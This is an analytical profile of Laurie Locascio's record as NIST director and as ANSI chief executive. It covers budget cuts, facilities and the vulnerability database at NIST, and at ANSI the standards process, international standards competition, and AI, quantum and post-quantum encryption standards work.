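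Locascio also inherited the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that advises small and medium-sized manufacturers. She told the Senate that manufacturing had once supported her home town in the Appalachian foothills, and that its loss in the 1980s had left people struggling for work. She promised to support the programme. Its centres worked with 27,574 manufacturers in 2020 and more than 36,000 in the year before her May 2024 testimony. The number of jobs that NIST credits the programme with creating or keeping rose much less, from 105,748 to just over 107,000. Because the pandemic began in 2020, the comparison is weak evidence that the programme improved under her.

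### More duties and less money

Congress cut NIST's 2024 budget by 10%, according to Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. Nextgov's *NIST's emerging tech work will be 'very difficult' without sustained funding* (2024) quotes her calling the cut "devastating". NIST put the loss to its own research at $33 million, excluding projects that members of Congress had requested. That is only about 4% of its research account, which was $812 million two years earlier.

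Even so, the cut was hard to absorb because Congress passed the budget late in the fiscal year. NIST had already committed much of its money, so it had to save on grants, contracts and travel that it had not yet paid for. It planned to take $12.3 million of the $33 million from grants and similar awards. Locascio told the committee that NIST had also stopped hiring and filling vacancies, which held up work on standards for electric vehicles and for clinical and biological measurements. Taylor (2024) reported in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* that the agency also cut the number of students and postdoctoral researchers.

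The cuts included a research centre led by Iowa State University that studied the statistics of forensic evidence, such as how confidently an examiner can match two samples. NIST had supported the centre for nine years and cancelled the tenth year of funding, worth $3.8 million. When Foushee asked why, NIST said the decision was "solely due to budgetary reductions" and did not reflect the centre's performance.

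NIST caused wider trouble when it scaled back its work on the National Vulnerability Database in February 2024. The database is a public catalogue of security flaws in software, to which NIST's analysts add standardised details so that companies' programs can automatically find the flaws that affect them. After the cutback, thousands of entries piled up without those details. The agency then hired a contractor and made as much as $8.5 million a year available for the database.

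That money came from the reduced research budget. To keep the database running, NIST cut back its standards and testing work for federal identity cards, its grants to universities and its attendance at some standards meetings. It expected to return to its earlier processing rate, but gave no date for clearing the backlog.

These were the choices most clearly within a director's authority, but NIST did not say in its answers who made each one. Locascio also had limited discretion because Congress had told the agency to protect certain fields, including critical and emerging technologies.

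Lucas praised NIST's AI work but said that the agency was small, that its resources were "spread exceptionally thin" and that the new duties might distract it from its core programmes. Locascio told the committee, "We can do more with more," and did not ask Congress to take any duties away. When Lofgren asked about a further 6% cut that House Republicans had proposed, Locascio said NIST would have to consider reducing its staff.

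Her request for 2025 shows where she and the administration wanted the money to go. The figures below are in millions of dollars:

| | 2022 budget | 2025 request |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 812 | 975 |
| Buildings | 80 | 311.5 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 175 | 212 |
| Projects requested by members of Congress | 163 | none |
| Total | 1,230 | 1,498.5 |

Buildings accounted for the largest increase. In February 2023 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had endorsed a plan to more than triple NIST's spending on construction and maintenance (Thomas, 2023, *Study Sounds Alarm on Decaying NIST Facilities*). They called for spending $300 million to $400 million a year on construction and major renovation for at least 12 years, according to Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST*.

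Locascio told the committee that roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars and that power failures in Boulder had damaged equipment in a laboratory that worked on energy-saving electronics. In Gaithersburg, NIST had suspended a service for calibrating radiation instruments because it could not control conditions in the building. More than half of the money she wanted for buildings, $178.3 million, was to finish renovating the radiation laboratories. Other projects included safety rails for roofs, which NIST ranked as its top fall risk.

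NIST's maintenance backlog had grown from $834.5 million when she was nominated to more than $1.1 billion in the 2023 fiscal year. Locascio had promised to make the buildings a priority and pressed for the money, but she could not make Congress provide it. Lofgren acknowledged in May 2024 that Congress had "not funded any real solutions".

According to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), Congress provided $87.8 million for buildings in 2025, excluding projects that members of Congress requested. This was the same as in 2024 and less than a third of what Locascio had sought. The figure rose to $128 million in 2026, over a year after she left. NIST judged in *Facilities Update* (2026) that this was enough to meet the Academies' target for maintenance, but that modernisation was still underfunded.

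## What has she done at ANSI?

ANSI's board elected Locascio president and chief executive on 7 October 2024, when she still had almost three months left as NIST director. She took office in January 2025. According to ANSI's *Dr. Laurie E. Locascio Named President and CEO* (2024), she succeeded Joe Bhatia, who was retiring after nearly two decades at the institute.

The overlap mattered because the two institutions work closely together. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, for instance, develops some American National Standards, and NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) makes ANSI's requirements the final authority on how it does so. Federal law limits what officials can do on matters affecting an employer they have agreed to join, and it temporarily restricts senior officials' contacts with their old agency. ANSI did not say in its announcement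 how Locascio would handle business between the two, before or after the move. She may still have had an arrangement, since press releases often leave out such details.

### From proposal to American National Standard

Hundreds of organisations, including trade associations and engineering societies, write standards. ANSI writes none itself, but accredits these organisations if their procedures are fair. A standard that one of them develops under ANSI's rules can become an American National Standard.

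A recent forensic project shows how the process starts. In its bulletin of 14 November 2025, ANSI (2025) gave notice of a planned standard for forensic serology, the testing of stains and residues for body fluids. The standard would set out how a laboratory must validate a method before using it, by establishing that the results are reliable and finding the method's limits. The notice also lists the interests that the committee should draw on: researchers, criminal justice, producers, government users, other users and the general interest. As ANSI (2023) summarised in a training presentation, its requirements include balance among such groups and "lack of dominance" by any of them. The laboratories that would have to pay for the extra testing therefore should not be able to decide alone what the standard requires.

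The committee writes a draft, and ANSI publishes a call for comments on it. Suppose a defence lawyer objects that the draft lets a laboratory validate a method on too few stains. Under the current rules, published in January 2025 (ANSI 2025), anyone with a "direct and material interest" can state a position, have it considered and appeal. The committee must therefore consider the objection and respond, either by agreeing on a change to the draft or by explaining why it rejects the objection. Consensus requires more than a bare majority but less than unanimity, so the standard can go ahead despite the lawyer's opposition. The lawyer can then appeal on the ground that the committee ignored the objection or broke another procedural rule, but not simply because it chose the wrong number of stains.

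ANSI's Board of Standards Review, one of four standing committees listed in *ANSI Board Approves By-Laws Changes* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2019), usually makes the final decision. It examines the evidence that the developer followed the rules, so ANSI's approval is a judgment about the process and offers only indirect assurance that the technical content is right. ANSI also checks on the developers themselves. In February 2026, it warned them that they could lose their accreditation if they did not confirm by 9 March that their procedures complied (ANSI, 2026).

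ANSI is also the US member of ISO and, through a national committee, of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology. Each country has one vote in these bodies. Companies, officials, academics and consumer groups first agree on an American position, and a delegation then tries to persuade other countries to support it.

### What the chief executive can decide

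As NIST director, Locascio supervised the agency's staff and could move some money between programmes, within limits that Congress set. Federal agencies must follow some of NIST's encryption standards once the Commerce secretary approves them.

She has less direct authority at ANSI. A board of up to 51 members decides any policy that would significantly change the institute's direction, according to ANSI. Independent developers write the standards and a committee approves them. The board's officers include Christian Dubay of the National Fire Protection Association, who led the search that chose her, and David Miller of the American Petroleum Institute. Both organisations write standards, so Locascio answers partly to the bodies whose work ANSI oversees. She can choose staff and propose priorities, but most of her visible work in her first two years has been bringing competitors together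 and speaking for the system in public.

### Her case for the American system

Locascio defends an arrangement in which private organisations write most standards and the government takes part as one interest among several. She made the case at length in February 2026 in a podcast, Issues in Science and Technology's *Who Sets the Standard?*

She argues first that moving early gives a company an advantage. If a committee adopts one company's method for measuring a quantum computer's performance, that company's products and suppliers already conform, while its rivals must adapt. A company that doesn't take part leaves the choice to others. In *Standards and Innovation*, a spring 2026 podcast from the International Federation of Standards Users (IFAN), she added that catching up with a finished standard costs more than helping to write it.

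Because each country has one vote in ISO, the United States has to persuade other countries, such as China, Germany and Brazil. Locascio thinks a delegation is most persuasive when it includes lawyers, consumers, entrepreneurs and academics as well as engineers. It also helps if the same people keep coming. Some of the academics she recruited to international nanotechnology work are still involved 20 years later, she said, but many experienced participants are now retiring. She told Issues in Science and Technology that she could accept losing a vote if the process was fair, which for her means open proceedings and technical arguments under principles set out in a World Trade Organization agreement.

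She believes that some governments are now undermining those principles. She says they flood committees on new technologies and may pay companies to press for proposals that serve a political aim and are not technically sound. She pointed to China's plan to lead in standards by 2035 and said that every Chinese engineer must learn about standards. She also criticised Europe for starting to dictate what standards should contain. She worries that each region will end up with its own rules, and that manufacturers will have to test the same product several times to sell it abroad.

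The reasoning is plausible, but she gave little evidence of how far the problem has gone. She did not name a committee that a government had captured or a vote that the United States had lost as a result. Her closest example was 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, where she said China leads in much of the intellectual property, but that could equally reflect good engineering. She also told one podcast that standards underpin 97% of world trade and the other 93%, and gave no source for either figure. Even a reliable figure would show only that trade depends on standards, whether companies or governments write them.

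Others outside ANSI share her concern about competition. In *Technical Standards*, Galante and Feldman (2025) called standards a forgotten tool of American statecraft and argued that the contest over AI is partly about who writes the standards.

On 2 October 2026 Locascio made the argument at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's event page, *Standards and Statecraft*, describes her theme as "playing the long game". According to the summary in CSIS's *Betting on America*, she argued that the US government should give companies incentives to pursue long-term goals in standards and make sure that the best American "technical diplomats" have seats on international committees.

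This seems to conflict with her complaint in February about countries that pay their companies to shape standards. The two positions are compatible if Washington pays people to attend but lets them make their own technical arguments, while other governments also decide what their delegates will say. That distinction would be difficult to maintain, since a government that pays for a delegation usually wants something from it. She may also struggle to get the help she wants. The Trump administration has not adopted the government's 2023 standards strategy for emerging technologies, which NIST worked to implement under her, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Ongoing Transformation*.

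### Speed, cost and access

Locascio acknowledged to IFAN that consensus standards can take years and that people had begun to criticise them for it. She attributed the delay to the rigour of the process and proposed to "build agility into the system" without lowering quality. She recalls that her own first standard, for collecting suspected biological weapons, took less than a year, even though public health officials and forensic investigators wanted different things from the same sample. But that standard addressed a narrow question that a recent anthrax attack had made urgent, while a committee on AI has to write rules for systems that their makers keep changing.

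ANSI gave the problem an afternoon at its Innovation Summit in Denver on 28 July 2026. In the programme, ANSI (2026) listed several ways to save time:

- NIST prepares "zero drafts" on AI, doing much of the work before a formal committee takes over.
- The National Electrical Manufacturers Association has a "standards sandbox", in which companies test a new technology under provisional guidelines and the guidelines change as they learn.
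- The Linux Foundation supplies templates that let a group start a standards project as easily as a shared software project.

These are other organisations' methods, and ANSI's contribution was to bring them to an audience. The programme includes no figures for how much time they save.

Taking part also costs money, even when a committee is open to everyone. ANSI's rules forbid "undue financial barriers", but they don't require developers to pay anyone's expenses. ANSI has had a special fund to help consumers attend since May 2022, before Locascio arrived (ANSI, 2025). She advises companies to join only the committees that matter most to their future. This is sensible advice for a small firm, but a large one can afford to join many more.

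Carl Malamud, founder of the non-profit Public.Resource.Org, raises a different objection, that people should not have to pay to read rules they must follow by law. Federal workplace regulations, for example, cite an American National Standard for protective eyewear that has sold for $65. Malamud's group put such standards online, and several of the organisations that wrote them sued for breach of copyright. ANSI supported the organisations, arguing that sales help pay for writing and updating standards. A district court ruled for the organisations in 2017, but in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that Malamud's group could post standards that had become part of the law for non-commercial purposes.

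Locascio told IFAN that standards bodies had served their users badly by sending them PDFs for decades, and that ANSI was working with ISO and the IEC on digital formats that fit into companies' own software. These formats would make standards more convenient for customers but would not help people who cannot afford them. She did not discuss price in either podcast.

### AI, quantum technology and encryption

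ANSI's broadest document under Locascio is the United States Standards Strategy, which it has updated every five years since 2000. She briefed federal officials on the new version in September 2025, warning in slides from ANSI (2025) that geopolitics could fragment international standards and harm American access to markets. The next month, ANSI and CSIS presented the draft at a public event, *A U.S. Standards Strategy for the 21st Century* (CSIS, 2025). ANSI released the final version in January 2026. It calls for wider participation, closer work with other countries, faster responses and more training. The strategy closely matches Locascio's priorities, but many organisations helped write it, and its effects will depend on whether they act on it.

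On AI, ANSI mainly brings the interested parties together. Much of the detailed American work takes place in AI Standards US, a committee of the accredited developer INCITS. At the summit's main conference on 29 July, speakers from Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM Research, NIST and elsewhere discussed what new standards AI needs. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that they concluded companies can assess the risks of the most advanced models largely by extending methods they already use. Where there is no record of past accidents, companies can work out how someone might misuse a model and set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.

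The speakers saw bigger gaps in the rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. For example, if one agent passes a job to another, the second may have no reliable way to show who authorised it. The speakers wanted coordinated standards for this that build on companies' existing security programmes.

ANSI did not announce a finished AI standard in its account of the conference. In the advance programme, ANSI (2026) promised a discussion of a "newly approved framework" for the most advanced AI but did not name the framework or say who had approved it, so there is no basis for crediting it to ANSI or Locascio. ISO and the IEC had published a standard for managing AI within an organisation in December 2023, a year before she took over.

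The afternoon was about quantum technology. Speakers from the quantum computing company IonQ, NIST and a Korean–American cooperation centre argued that the industry needs common measurements that no company can develop alone. Without them, a buyer cannot tell whether one firm's machine is better than another's. Locascio made a similar case for neutral measurement research to Congress in 2017. Here too, ANSI reported a discussion but no completed standard.

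Locascio's clearest organisational change was the appointment of ANSI's first chief of strategic initiatives. ANSI (2026) announced on 8 September that R. Douglas Leonard Jr. would take the post on 1 October and work directly with her. Leonard had run ANSI's accreditation subsidiary, which assesses laboratories and certification bodies, since 2021. Her reasons for the appointment were the rise of AI and quantum computing, and "shifting global dynamics". It is too early to judge the appointment by its results.

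In November ANSI turned to encryption. NIST had published standards designed to resist quantum computers in 2024, but organisations still have to replace their older methods, which is difficult when a method is built into thousands of programs and devices. Engineers call the ability to swap one method for another cryptographic agility, and NIST's definition adds that security and operations must continue during the swap. A bank, for example, might have all its programs use one shared encryption component, so that its engineers only have to change that component. The systems it connects to must also support the new method, so companies need to coordinate.

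Federal agencies are far from ready for quantum computers that could break some current encryption. *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found in October that none of the 24 agencies it examined had fully carried out three recommended preparations. Some had no process for listing the encryption they use. Most experts cited in the report expect such a computer, possibly as soon as the 2030s, and an attacker can store stolen data until it can be decrypted.

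*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies which of NIST's older standards are vulnerable and which ones should replace them. ANSI, meanwhile, proposes to coordinate standards across industries so that future replacements are easier. In *Preparing for Quantum* (2026), published on 9 November, it said it was "exploring" such an initiative at industry's request and invited comments. This work is at an earlier stage than the forensic standard, which already had a defined scope and a list of interests for its committee.
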